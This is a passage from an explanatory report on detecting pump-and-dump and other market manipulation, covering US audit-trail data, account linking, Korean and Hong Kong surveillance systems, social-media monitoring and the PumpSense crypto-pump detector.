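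*Fighting market abuse in the age of AI* (DeNigris, 2026) argues that firms now need models of this kind. DeNigris writes that fixed rules produce overwhelming numbers of false positives and cannot adapt as manipulators change their methods. He is a marketing director at NICE Actimize, which sells surveillance software, so his confidence should be discounted somewhat. His criticism of fixed rules matches what regulators have found, but a learning model would not necessarily make fewer mistakes, because it has weaknesses of its own.

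One weakness is that the model can learn to treat the effects of a promotion as normal. Suppose the share in the volume example has been promoted for a long time, and that for half of the training period it traded around 350,000 shares a day instead of 200,000. The average is now 275,000 and the standard deviation about 96,000, so another day of 350,000 shares has a z-score of only 0.8. A simple volume rule has the same weakness if the firm keeps updating its average, but there an analyst can see the problem in two numbers. It may be much harder to find in a model with hundreds of inputs.

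New accounts are also difficult to assess because they have no past behaviour to compare with. The model can compare them with similar customers instead, but the results depend on how well those customers are chosen.

An anomaly model may also be best at finding the victims. FINRA has seen criminals break into brokerage accounts, sell the customers' investments and use the money to buy the shares targeted in a pump and dump. A good model should flag these trades because they differ sharply from the customer's usual behaviour. A customer persuaded by a post may make the same trades by choice. In both cases the alert can help the broker protect its customer and may reveal which share the scheme targets, but it does not identify the person selling that share.

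AI can also help later by sorting alerts for analysts, as in the Nasdaq trial that Sio describes. Better sorting saves time, but it cannot add facts missing from the trading record.

### When the manipulator's orders are ordinary

The European Commission's definition of a pump and dump covers someone who takes a position and then engages in "further buying activity and/or disseminating misleading positive information" to attract other buyers. The "and/or" matters for surveillance because a manipulator who keeps buying to push up the price leaves a pattern of aggressive orders, while one who relies entirely on posts can buy once, wait, and sell once. In the second case, the records may contain no cancelled orders, no trades with an accomplice and no rush of trading at the close.

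Most of the abnormal trading then comes from the people who were deceived. Their synchronised purchases can look more suspicious than the fraudsters' sales, as the allegations about Ostin illustrate.

AI-written commentary may also make the schemes smaller. If promotion costs almost nothing, a profit as modest as Sun's can be worth the trouble, and small positions are the hardest to distinguish from other people's trading. Lower costs give some reason to expect this shift, but one penalty is not enough to show that it is under way.

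### Where trading records still help

Someone sells every share that a deceived investor buys, so an analyst who has identified a suspicious rise can list everyone who sold during it, remove those who had held the share for years, and rank the rest by how much they sold and how recently they had bought. The list may be short for a thinly traded share, but for a heavily traded one it may still contain hundreds of people who were just lucky.

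Suppose the trader from the volume example chooses a stock with an average daily volume of 10,000 shares and a standard deviation of 3,000. His purchase of 5,000 shares raises the day's total to 15,000. The z-score is about 1.7, so a volume rule with a threshold of 2 doesn't flag the trading. But he has bought a third of the shares traded that day, so a rule that measures each buyer's percentage of the volume would flag him. The European Commission lists unusual concentration among one person or a few people as an indicator for several kinds of manipulation. It is far from proof, since anyone building a meaningful stake in a tiny company may account for much of the trading, including honest funds that specialise in such companies.

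Concentration is stronger evidence of manipulation when it involves the whole supply of shares. FINRA describes nominees selling to foreign omnibus accounts, which can end up with much of the company's public float (the shares available for outside investors to trade). Sometimes the company sells a large block privately to selected foreign investors without proper disclosure. Either way, a few holders have most of the stock before the promotion starts. This build-up can be visible weeks before the first post, so it is one of the few signs that could let a surveillance team act before anyone loses money.

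FINRA used to see these schemes mostly around a company's initial public offering. It now sees them more frequently months later, often more than once in the same company, so a surveillance team could reasonably watch previously pumped shares more closely. FINRA also advises brokers to check for payments between a company and the brokers' customers, and for customers whom the company referred to the broker handling its offering. In October 2025, FINRA began a targeted examination of how brokers handle share offerings by small listed companies that operate abroad.

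These checks work best against large schemes that involve the company or its major holders. In the Ostin case, one associate allegedly deposited millions of shares with a broker and soon sold most of them, which is hard to overlook. When someone unconnected to the company buys a few thousand shares and writes about them, there are no company payments or large stock deposits to find.

Looking for repeated well-timed trades may be the best hope of catching someone like that. Suppose eight small shares jump in price over a year, and an active trader has a 5% chance of happening to buy shortly before any given jump and sell during it. Among a million such traders, about 5,800 would do this at least three times by luck, but on average fewer than one would do it at least six times. An account with six such trades would be well worth investigating, even if each trade was small.

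The 5% is the weak point in this calculation, because some people trade only small, volatile shares and are skilled at spotting a rise early. If their chance is 30% for each jump, about one in ninety of them will reach six without publishing any commentary. An analyst therefore has to compare a suspect with similar traders, not with the general public. The count also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person, because six exits from six accounts look like six people who were each lucky once.

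## Linking accounts, venues and related products

To find out whether one person controls several accounts, an analyst has to combine records from different brokers and exchanges, sometimes in different countries.

Trading is spread across exchanges even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a customer orders 5,000 shares, and the broker's software splits the order among five exchanges to get the best prices. Each exchange receives an order for 1,000 shares from the broker, but it can't see the other four orders and usually doesn't know who the customer is. If the customer bought because she was about to publish a false story, each exchange sees only a fifth of the purchase and has no reason to investigate it.

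### Joining the venues

In the US, FINRA does most of this linking. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, says in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that it carries out cross-market surveillance under contract for 26 self-regulatory organisations, which operate 35 equities and options exchanges. The SEC's April 2026 list of self-regulatory organisations includes 26 besides FINRA, so FINRA appears to have contracts with every exchange on it, though some contracts may cover only part of an exchange's surveillance.

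FINRA's algorithms, many of which use AI, review hundreds of billions of market events a day. That is consistent with the Consolidated Audit Trail, which took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. When the algorithms find something suspicious, FINRA investigates or refers the matter to the SEC or another agency. Cook does not say how many of these leads turn out to be manipulation, so the figures don't measure how well FINRA's monitoring works.

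Before the audit trail existed, regulators had to merge separate records for shares and options. The records often had no detail in common, such as an order number, which made merging them unreliable. The SEC describes the process as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. Now each firm that handles an order reports both the order number it received and the one it passed on. The database uses these numbers to link the order from firm to firm and gives the whole chain a single identifier. The five orders for 1,000 shares can therefore be traced to one order for 5,000.

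Analysts still cannot always trace an order on an exchange to the customers behind it. Brokers sometimes combine several customers' orders into one larger order before sending it to an exchange. Some firms take orders in one computer system and execute them in another, with no direct link between the two, and the SEC has excused those firms from reporting the connection between the customers' orders and the combined order until January 2028. An analyst can then see both sets of orders but may not be able to match them.

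Comparing records from different venues also requires synchronized clocks. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, or within one second for clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports, according to Legis1. If one clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another 50 milliseconds slow, events less than a tenth of a second apart can appear in the wrong order. This matters for reconstructing a burst of automated orders, but hardly for determining whether someone bought shares the day before publishing an article.

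Exchanges share information on cases that cross their boundaries through an older arrangement, the Intermarket Surveillance Group, whose members include futures exchanges and exchanges abroad. An exchange generally has to know what to ask for, so the group is more useful for following up a suspicion than for spotting misconduct in the first place.

### Joining the accounts

The audit trail links a person's accounts without storing a tax number. A broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into another value and sends only that value. A separate part of the system converts the value again to produce the customer code. The same number produces the same code at every broker, so one person's accounts share a code. The brokers never learn the code. Foreign customers may be harder to link reliably, since many have no US tax number.

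The SEC defines the customer as the account holder plus anyone else from whom the broker is authorised to take trading instructions. If a man trades in his aunt's account by logging in with her password, the records therefore show only the aunt, unless the broker is authorised to take instructions from him.

To find out who made a suspicious trade, the regulator asks the broker, usually through the electronic blue sheets. These have no field for the customer code or for the brokers' own account identifiers, so the regulator must either write to the broker separately or match the broker's answer to the trades by details such as date, price and quantity. Brokers normally have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request.

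An investigation into commentary may have to work in the other direction, from a person to their trades. Suppose investigators know who wrote a false article about a company and want to know whether she traded on it. They can't search the audit trail for her name, because it no longer contains names. They could send brokers a blue-sheet request for everyone who traded the company's shares in the relevant weeks and look for her in the answers. They would not find her this way if she had instead traded something else, such as a futures contract or a competitor's shares.

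### The audit trail in late 2026

In 2026 the trail began to hold less information about customers and to keep data for less time. In January the SEC ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years, as described earlier. In March it removed the identification numbers of large traders. A person generally counts as a large trader after trading two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, so this change makes little difference to cases like Sun's. Both orders changed the customer reference database, and the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2026-01* (2026) sets out what brokers must now report to it.

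Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that the March order also allowed the deletion of trading data more than three years old. The previous limit was five years. Three years of data is enough for most single schemes, but the shorter history limits the search for people who repeatedly trade well around false posts, because each additional year of data makes that search more effective. Brokers must keep some of the same records for six years, so a regulator can still recover part of an older pattern by requesting those records.

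Cost was a major reason for cutting back. In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025, then cut it to about $156 million for 2026. Under the November proposal, Congress would pay instead of the industry, and Randall reports that the SEC hopes to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million.

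It is unclear how much access the exchanges and FINRA would have if the SEC took over the trail. Nasdaq and Cboe, which each run several exchanges, have argued for equal access among self-regulatory organisations. Access matters because the trail is now the only source that follows individual orders across all US share and options markets. FINRA retired its own order database in 2021, so if it lost access to the trail or had to wait longer for the data, its cross-market surveillance would suffer even if brokers reported as much as before. Comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027.

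### Investor identity in Hong Kong and Korea

Hong Kong's regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, can match an order in listed securities to a client's name without asking the broker first. Since March 2023, brokers have had to give each client a number and attach it to the client's orders. They separately send the client's name and identity-document details to a central database.

A client of three Hong Kong brokers has three numbers, which the regulator can connect through the client's identity document. In the American system, the same client would have a single code with no name attached. Both methods can reveal that the three accounts belong to one person, but the Hong Kong regulator also learns immediately who that person is. This could save weeks for an investigator who starts with the author of a post. The advantage is smaller when orders come from abroad, because the number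 then generally identifies the foreign broker rather than the broker's clients.

Korea Exchange used to monitor each trading account separately. In 2025 the authorities switched it to monitoring by person, using a disguised form of the national registration number to group accounts. If someone used four accounts at four brokers to buy 3% each of a small company's daily trading volume, no single account would trigger a rule set at 10%, but their combined 12% would.

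Grouping accounts by person also removes some false alarms. For example, a transfer of shares between a customer's old and new accounts may look like trading between two parties until the exchange knows that she owns both. Grouping by person does not help when the second account belongs to someone else, such as a cousin.

### More venues and longer hours

Korea is also a test case for surveillance when trading is spread across several venues and sessions. Since March 2025, Korea Exchange has competed with Nextrade, which trades many of the same shares and stays open into the evening. Korea Exchange now has its own after-market. 최 (2026) reports in *한국거래소, 애프터마켓 '불공정거래 특별감시TF' 전격 가동* that on 21 September 2026 the exchange announced a nine-person task force to watch for unfair trading in the new session until the end of the year. Three members work on surveillance, three on prevention and three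 on short selling.

A new evening session is hard to monitor in its first weeks because volume alerts have little history to compare against. Daytime figures are a poor substitute because evening trading is usually thinner. In a thin market, it also takes fewer persuaded readers to move the price by a given amount, and many private investors read posts in the evening, when they can now trade on them immediately.

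The temporary task force seems sensible, since people can judge unusual trading while data is collected for the automatic rules. It is a precaution, though, and does not show that manipulation has increased. The same problem is coming to the US, where the SEC notes that several exchanges have sought to extend their hours.

### A post about a share, a profit in options

The trade that profits from a post may be in a different product, as in the soda ash case. In a hypothetical example, a share is priced at $10. A call option gives its owner the right to buy the share at a fixed price until a certain date. A trader pays 20 cents a share for options to buy at $11. Each contract covers 100 shares, so 200 contracts cost her $4,000.

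She then publishes a false story about a takeover. Readers buy, the share price rises to $12, and the options are worth $1.20 a share. She sells them for $24,000, a profit of $20,000. To make the same profit from shares, she would have had to buy 10,000 of them for $100,000.

The options buyer doesn't appear in the share-trading records. The dealer who sold her the options probably does, because dealers usually protect themselves against a rise by buying some of the shares. If the option gains about 25 cents for each dollar the share gains, a dealer who has sold options on 20,000 shares would buy about 5,000. An analyst listing everyone who bought shares before the story would find the dealer, who has an innocent explanation, and miss the customer.

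| Record | What it shows in this example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Share orders and trades | The readers' purchases and the dealer's hedge | Consolidated Audit Trail; each exchange for its own market |
| Option orders and trades | One customer code buying 200 contracts before the story and selling them after it | Consolidated Audit Trail; each options exchange for its own market |
| Daily option positions | How long she held the contracts, if the position is large enough to report | Options Clearing Corporation, which settles US options trades |
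| Customer details | The name, address and employer behind the code | Her broker |
| Posts and registration details | The wording and time of the story, and who opened the account | The social media platform |
| Payments | Who received the money, if the account holder was a front | Banks |

US surveillance is well placed to find the trade, because the audit trail covers both shares and listed options and uses the same customer code for both. The options may make her more conspicuous. If 40 of these contracts usually trade in a day, an order for 200 stands out far more than an order for 5,000 shares in a company whose daily volume is 200,000. But many people buy cheap options on a hunch, and some of them are bound to do it just before a rumour.

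If the false story is about an oil producer and the trader buys oil futures, the audit trail doesn't cover the trade. The futures exchange, the brokers and a different federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, hold those records. The customer code doesn't extend to the futures market either, so investigators would have to get names from both markets and compare them.

An analyst also has to think of checking related products. A false story about one company can affect its options, competitors and suppliers, a fund that holds its shares, and the commodity it produces, but searching all of them creates false leads. If an analyst checks 20 related products, and each has a 5% chance of showing something odd on an ordinary day, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because related products tend to move together,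 but a wide search will still often turn up a suspicious trade unrelated to the post. It makes more sense to start with the products the story would most obviously affect, then look for a customer who also appears elsewhere in the case.

### Where the links run out

Nominee accounts are the oldest gap in linking trades to the people behind them. A customer code identifies the person who opened the account, so a nominee who trades on someone else's instructions looks like an independent investor. Investigators can look for accounts that repeatedly trade the same small-company shares within minutes of one another, or that send their profits to the same bank account. Brokers may also have login records that show several customers using one device. Each of these patterns has innocent explanations, such as a married couple sharing a computer, and most of the evidence is outside the trading record.

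Offshore brokers create a similar problem on a larger scale. To find the clients behind a foreign institution's omnibus account, the SEC usually has to ask a regulator abroad. Most major securities regulators, including those of the US, China and Hong Kong, have signed a 2002 agreement drawn up by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). The agreement lets them request the records needed to reconstruct a trade and identify whoever owns or controls the account.

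The agreement works case by case. The foreign regulator has to find the records, and may discover that the client is another broker in a third country, which requires another request. This can be worthwhile for a scheme like the alleged one at Ostin, with more than $100 million at stake, but is much harder to justify for a profit the size of Sun's.

Crypto venues can be even harder to monitor. Some offer tokens or derivatives that follow the price of listed shares, so a trader could profit from a false post about a company without trading on the stock market. The Consolidated Audit Trail doesn't cover these products. A public blockchain records transfers between addresses but not the owners' names, and trades settled on a crypto exchange's own books may never appear on the blockchain. Korea has built surveillance for its domestic crypto exchanges, but a national system can't compel a venue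 abroad to supply its customers' records.

All of these gaps existed before language models. The main effect of AI-written text is probably to increase the number of cases that cross borders, with the posts, the victims and the brokerage account in different countries. If schemes also become smaller, investigators will still have to send the same letters to brokers and foreign regulators for each one.

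Other uses of AI affect account links more directly. Cook says that FINRA has warned brokers about criminals using generative AI to open accounts fraudulently or take over existing ones. A customer code would then lead investigators to the person whose identity the criminal stole. However, this problem comes from forged documents and stolen passwords, and would exist even if people wrote every post about the share themselves.

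### The case against a large identity database

Collecting more names would help fill in missing links, but there are good reasons to be wary of it. The American Securities Association, a trade group that led opposition to the trail's collection of personal data, calls the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". It argues that the trail exposed Americans to warrantless government surveillance and to hackers working for foreign states. In a letter to the SEC, the association also argues that collecting this information violated the constitutional right to privacy.

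The SEC's own record partly supports the security argument. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the association cited an inspector general's investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof that stored personal data is a continuing risk. Better protection against hackers would not prevent misuse by insiders, and the SEC has asked for advice on how to stop an official from using the trail to target someone out of personal or political hostility.

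Removing names from the audit trail reduces these risks but shifts some of them to blue sheets, which regulators now rely on more. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, says a single blue-sheet response can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. A request for everyone who traded a popular share collects the details of many people whom nobody suspects.

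To find manipulation, analysts mostly need the customer code, which lets them see that six accounts belong to one person without knowing who she is. They need names later, and for far fewer people. Privacy and speed would therefore both improve if regulators could use a secure system to send a broker a few account identifiers and get back only those customers' details. Industry groups have proposed versions of this system, and FINRA was considering how to build one in March 2026. Investigators who start with the author of a post rather than a trade would still be unsure which broker to ask.

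## Collecting and reading public posts

Brokers must send regulators their trading records, but no one is required to send them public posts. A surveillance team that wants to know why people suddenly started buying a share has to find the relevant posts itself, on platforms it does not run and in whatever slang people use there.

Public posts are worth collecting because many investors look for information on social media. According to FINRA's *Social Media-Influenced Investing* (2025), 24% of people in a US survey said they got financial information there. The figure was 35% among those under 30 and 13% among those aged 65 and over. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found a wider gap, with 38% of people aged 18 to 35 relying on social media for financial news, compared with 4.5% of those over 55. These surveys measure where people look for information, not how many bought something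 because of a post.

Some readers of public posts are computer programs. FINRA describes brokers, hedge funds and asset managers that use sentiment scores, which automatically measure how positive or negative people are about an asset. One exchange-traded fund follows an index of the US shares with the most positive coverage online. False posts could therefore influence trading without persuading anyone, much as they did in Byrd's simulation, although shifting a whole fund would presumably take far more posts than shifting one small share.

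### From a post to an alert

An exchange that wants to monitor what people are writing about a small mining company, for example, begins by choosing forums, video channels and chat groups where investors in such companies talk. Its monitoring system can only flag posts from the sources the exchange has chosen.

Software then collects new posts and saves the text, the author's username, the time and, where the platform shows it, the number of readers. It has to keep its own copy in case the author later edits or deletes the post.

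The next step is to identify the asset each post is about. Investors may use the company's name, its ticker (the short code under which it trades) or a nickname. Tickers alone are unreliable because many are also ordinary words. Some crypto tokens have the tickers FOR and AT, so a program that searches only for tickers will find matches in almost any English paragraph.

The system can then score the post's tone, usually as positive, negative or neutral, and pick out its factual claims. The claims are often more useful than the tone. A tool that gave each article a single score would probably have marked Sun's soda ash stories as negative, and an analyst looking for excessive enthusiasm would have ignored them. But an analyst could telephone the company to check his claim that production had stopped.

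A day's post count is only meaningful when compared with the company's normal count. If the mining company usually gets 4 posts a day, with a standard deviation of 3, then 25 posts today give a z-score of 7. The same 21 extra posts would not stand out for a famous company that gets 5,000 a day with a standard deviation of 800. Counting posts therefore works best for obscure companies, whose share prices are also the easiest for a pump and dump to move.

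Whether the system counts posts or readers affects what it detects. Sun's burst of earthquake articles would probably have stood out in any count of posts about one soda ash producer, but might not have stood out in a count of readers, because few people read them. Weighting posts by readership directs analysts towards the ones that can do the most harm, but it also hides small attempts like his, so keeping both counts seems sensible.

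Finally, the system passes unusual cases to an analyst, who reads the posts, checks the claims and looks at the trading. Many will turn out to be innocent, such as those involving "meme stocks", which become popular mainly through enthusiasm on social media.

### The Korea Exchange system

Korea Exchange's system for monitoring commentary, one of the better-documented ones, grew out of a program for dealing with spam text messages. In 2020 the exchange arranged to receive data from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which collects the public's complaints about spam. Jin-gyu Lee, in *KISA-KRX Join Hands to Prevent 'Stock Purchase Recommendation Spam' Damage*, reports that 1.5 million of the previous year's 17 million complaints concerned messages about shares, more than any other subject except gambling and illegal loans. Software that searches the web could not have found these private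 messages, but the exchange could learn of them through recipients' complaints.

The exchange combined these complaints with market data. It marked a stock on any day when people had reported spam about it and its price or trading volume had risen beyond a set limit. If it marked the same stock on two days out of five, it immediately issued a public caution. It had issued 167 of these cautions by the end of 2020. Minwoo Lee, in *Focused Management on Stocks Including 'Jusik Leading Room' Spam Messages*, reports that the stocks rose by an average of 5.13% on the day before the caution and fell by 3.48% on the day itself. Lee also reports that average volume dropped from about 17 million shares to 7.5 million.

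The exchange took this as evidence that the cautions calmed the market. They may well have, but the rule selects stocks just after an unusual rise, and such rises often fade on their own. To measure the effect of a caution, the exchange would have to compare these stocks with similar ones that rose just as sharply but received no caution.

The newer system began operating on 3 February 2026. *AI-driven Stock Market Monitoring System Adopted to Boost Early Response Capacity* (2026), published by the Financial Services Commission, Korea's main financial regulator, explains that attempts to influence share prices with false information online had increased, and there was too much material for the authorities to check by hand. The exchange trained the system on online posts, reported spam texts, YouTube videos, and price data for stocks previously under suspicion. The system learned a set of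 indicators from these examples, which the commission calls objective but does not list. It now monitors new material, gives each stock a score, and flags those where unfair trading seems most likely.

Once a stock is flagged, people at the authorities check whether there has been suspicious trading in it and investigate further if they think it necessary. The Korea Times' *KRX to introduce AI monitoring system to prevent pump-and-dump schemes* (2026) adds that a person watches the stock's price and takes preventive measures if needed.

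The system flags stocks rather than people, so an analyst still has to find out who wrote the posts and whether they traded. This makes the system less powerful but also less intrusive, because an honest investor who writes enthusiastically about a flagged stock has not been accused of anything.

The software's training material is a more serious concern. The examples came from stocks that had fallen under suspicion, so the software learned to find cases like those the authorities already knew how to find. This may not matter if AI-written commentary looks much like older promotions, but the system could give low scores to new cases if the commentary differs in wording or comes from different places. Price data would help somewhat, because a sharp rise looks the same whoever wrote the posts.

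The Financial Services Commission expects the system to shorten the first stage of analysis and widen the range of material that the exchange can monitor in real time. The commission gave no precision or recall figures when it announced the system, and as of early December 2026 neither it nor the exchange is known to have published any results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system finds schemes that complaints and ordinary trading alerts would have missed.

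In July 2026 the authorities announced plans to improve the exchange's AI surveillance. *‘출범 1년’ 주가조작 합동대응단, 10여건 검찰 고발⋯“AI 감시·제재 강화”* (임, 2026) reports that they want the AI to detect offences on YouTube and social media and analyse them together with trading patterns. Trading patterns could bring an analyst closer to a suspect than prices can, because a price is the combined result of everybody's orders. The authorities also want the power to request communications records, partly to trace how information passed between people. The announcement marked the first anniversary of a joint enforcement team that had uncovered about ten serious cases. 임's examples are price manipulation by very wealthy investors and insider dealing by a brokerage executive, neither of which obviously depends on reading public posts.

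### Korea's crypto monitoring

Korea's Financial Supervisory Service has built a separate system for crypto markets. In February 2026 it was planning software to interpret suspicious text about thousands of crypto assets (The Korea Times, 2026). On 20 August it announced that it was using AI to look for illegal activity in posts and videos. The software converts speech into text, then a generative AI model examines the context and estimates how likely it is that someone has broken the law (The Asia Business Daily, *Unfair Coin Trading, No More*). One target is "leading rooms", online groups in which an organiser tells followers what to buy and may have bought it beforehand.

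This estimate can help a small staff decide what to read first, but it is not reliable enough for much more. The model can detect that a speaker promises guaranteed profits or tells people to buy within the next ten minutes, but the transcript does not contain the speaker's trades. A careless enthusiast with no position could easily get a worse score than a careful manipulator. The supervisor also uses complaints, whistleblower reports and press coverage to decide which unusual trading to study more closely, which should correct some of these errors.

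### Other authorities and commercial feeds

There is less public information about other countries. FINRA writes that exchanges use sentiment tools for surveillance and that some produce a risk score by comparing social media activity with trading and prices. As an example, it cites an article by Tony Sio of Nasdaq, who suggests using numbers of posts, reposts and followers to identify who has the most influence over a company's shares. Nasdaq sells surveillance software as well as running exchanges, so the article is better evidence of what its tools can do than of how often anyone uses them.

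For Europe, FINRA cites a 2024 analysis in which the European Securities and Markets Authority compared share prices with measures of online sentiment and attention. This is research into whether posts affect prices, not a system that alerts investigators every morning.

Australia's securities regulator took a more direct approach in 2021, when it joined a Telegram group that was organising pumps of listed shares and posted a warning that it could see the trades and identify the traders. This does not require elaborate software when a group is open to anyone and its members discuss their plans in plain English. India's regulator has concentrated on removing material. In March 2025 it said it had worked with the platforms to take down more than 70,000 misleading posts and accounts since the previous October. That figure covers all kinds of misleading investment content, so it cannot be used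 to work out how many of the posters were also trading.

An exchange that doesn't want to build its own collection system can buy a feed. Stockpulse, which sells social media data to financial firms, advertises one for trading surveillance in *Detect Pump & Dump Early*. The company lists X, TikTok, Reddit, Discord, Telegram and YouTube among its sources and offers alerts about suspicious behaviour by financial influencers. It also promises to ensure that "no suspicious discussions or activities go unnoticed", which cannot be literally true because many discussions take place in private groups.

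Stockpulse publishes no test results alongside these claims. A buyer could reasonably ask the company to run its system on data from before a dozen known schemes and show how many it would have flagged, how early, and how many stocks that were not being manipulated it would have flagged in the same weeks. The same questions apply to the Korean systems. An authority's use of a system shows that the authority found it worth having, which is slightly better evidence than an advertisement, but the system's accuracy is still unknown.

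### PumpSense: a system with published scores

Researchers have published the kind of figures that exchanges and vendors have not. *PumpSense* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) presents a detector for one type of crypto scheme. In this scheme, the organisers of a Telegram group announce that a pump will begin at, say, 4 p.m., without naming the coin. At 4 p.m. they name it, and members race to buy before the price rises too far. The organisers, who bought the coin earlier, sell to them.

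The researchers collected 283,017 messages posted from mid-2017 to mid-2023 in 39 public Telegram groups known for pump-and-dump schemes. They read every message and found 2,246 announcements that started a pump. To check the labels, a second person reviewed 5,000 samples, half of them containing announcements, and agreed with the original label almost every time.

An isolated message can be hard to interpret, so the detector examines windows of eleven messages: a central message, the five before it and the five after. The researchers trained their models on the earliest 60% of the data, adjusted them on the next 20%, and tested them on the most recent 20%. Splitting the data by date matters because neighbouring windows share up to ten messages, so a random split would have put much of the test material in the training data.

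The study compared three models. LightGBM combines many small decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the words in a window. BGE-M3 is a neural network that uses word order and context. The third model was one of OpenAI's GPT models, a general-purpose language model given written instructions. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

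| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9.4 microseconds |
| BGE-M3 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 50 milliseconds |
| GPT | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.6 seconds |

At these rates, LightGBM would catch about 370 of the 420 announcements in the test data and raise about 150 false alarms, while BGE-M3 would catch about 328 and raise about 40. Mahrous and Di Pietro prefer LightGBM for the first check, despite its lower F1 score, because a person or a slower model can dismiss false alarms later but can't act on pumps that were never flagged.

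The simple model does well because the announcements are so alike. The phrase "minutes left" appears in about 41% of the announcement windows and only 2% of the others. The detector may do worse on announcements written by a language model, which could vary the wording. The scores do not measure this, because the data end only months after ChatGPT made it easy for anyone to produce fresh wording.

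### Why the language model comes second

Once LightGBM has flagged a window, the system still has to identify the coin the organisers chose and the exchange where it trades. Earlier researchers often used a list of tickers and took the first match. When Mahrous and Di Pietro tried this with more than 12,000 tickers, it identified none of the 420 coins correctly, largely because some tickers are also common words. Among language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the coin and the exchange right in 91% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 90% and DeepSeek-V3 in 83%.

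About 1% of windows reach this stage. The researchers cite cost, speed and unpredictability as reasons for not using a language model on everything. Speed would not have been a great obstacle with their own six years of messages, because GPT could process all 283,017 windows in about 47 hours at 0.6 seconds each. But they also mention a collection of 400 million Telegram messages from about 121,000 channels. One copy of the model would need more than seven years to read those, while LightGBM could do it in about an hour.

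The argument about accuracy is probably more out of date. GPT's detection scores were the worst of the three and varied a great deal with the model and the instructions, but the models tested are now well behind the best available, and a current one might well beat LightGBM. It would still cost much more per message, so it makes sense to discard the obvious cases first with a cheap model, as long as that model's recall is high. A language model applied afterward cannot recover the 12% of pumps that LightGBM misses.

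### How far the results carry over

About 29% of the detector's flags were wrong, but it wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the test windows that contained no pump announcement. That rate is manageable in groups devoted to pumps, where roughly one window in a hundred contains an announcement. At the same rate, a million windows of ordinary investment chat would produce about 2,700 false alarms and might contain only a handful of real announcements. The true rate might be lower there, because ordinary investors seldom count down the minutes to a purchase, but nobody can know without testing it.

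Processing time is only part of the delay. A window that includes five later messages isn't complete until people have sent them. The researchers also tested windows containing only past and current messages, but their best score came from a version that included later ones. A delay of a few messages would hardly matter for a share that promoters push for two months. In a crypto pump, however, the price can rise by more than 60% within minutes, and much of the damage may be done by the time an analyst opens the alert.

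PumpSense mainly detects schemes that organisers announce openly. Sun's articles looked like news reports, and the organisers of the Ostin groups allegedly presented their instructions as investment advice, so neither needed a countdown. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge that other types of manipulation could require different methods.

### Posts that are hard to collect or understand

Private groups are probably the largest gap. When promoters advertise on social media and then move to a messaging app, as they allegedly did with Ostin, a surveillance team can collect the advertisement but not the later instruction to buy. Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that their detector should also be useful for private groups, because public groups often repeat private messages after a short delay. That may be true of crypto pumps that depend on attracting a crowd, but the organisers of a private investment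 club have much less reason to repeat their messages in public. Korea's spam complaints suggest that authorities could also obtain private messages by making it easy for members to forward suspicious ones, although people tend to complain after they have lost money.

Software that checks a forum once an hour can miss a post that is published and deleted between visits. Continuous collection reduces this risk. The platform may still have a copy of a missed post, but an investigator has to know that the post existed before asking for it.

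Access to the platforms is neither free nor guaranteed. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users that year. An exchange can pay the platform or buy from a company like Stockpulse, but either way the platform can change the price or the terms. Such a change can also distort the comparison with normal traffic. If a feed loses half its sources overnight, a share that usually gets 40 posts a day may appear to get 20, and a real promotion could bring the figure back to 40 without raising an alert.

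Video is harder to search than text, though both Korean systems now include it. A transcript contains what the speaker said but not a chart or ticker shown only on screen. Images cause similar trouble on Telegram, where about 11% of the announcements in PumpSense included one and a few gave the coin's name only in the image.

Even a perfect transcript may not be enough to detect manipulation. On 2 December 2026 the Financial Services Commission decided to refer a crypto influencer to criminal investigators. *코인 투자법 알려준다더니 시세조종…금융당국, 핀플루언서 적발* (송, 2026) reports that the influencer had taught trading techniques on YouTube and then allegedly used them to manipulate prices. A trading lesson need not contain a false statement or name the coin the teacher will later trade, so a system that examined only the video might have found nothing wrong.

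Firms told FINRA that sentiment tools may also struggle with sarcasm, idioms and context, especially across several languages. Current language models handle all of these much better than software that sorts text into positive, negative and neutral, so the remaining language problem is probably more about collecting posts than interpreting them. For example, a Korean exchange may be able to translate Portuguese well but miss a post on a Brazilian forum because nobody thought to include that forum.

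When a post doesn't name an asset, even a good reader may be unable to identify it. "The company we discussed on Tuesday is about to announce something big" doesn't identify the company without Tuesday's conversation. Reading a longer span of messages helps if the earlier message is in the same group, but the author may have named the company in a video or a private chat.

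## Telling coordinated or machine-written posts from ordinary ones

Once a surveillance team has collected the posts about a share, it can ask whether a language model wrote them, whether the accounts are acting together, and whether the claims are false. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one, and the answers can come in any combination. Sun's soda ash articles were machine-written and false, but they all came from one account. The investor who changed "iron ore" to "soda ash" in a news report spread a false story without needing a language model. If a retired engineer asked a model to translate her accurate analysis of a mining company into English, her post would be machine-written, independent and true.

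Only coordination and falsehood bear directly on manipulation. Coordination can mislead readers even when no post contains a false statement, because twenty accounts run by one person look like twenty people who reached the same view. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, call this astroturfing and say the deception lies in the appearance of a crowd. Coordination also gives investigators more accounts they can use to find the person responsible.

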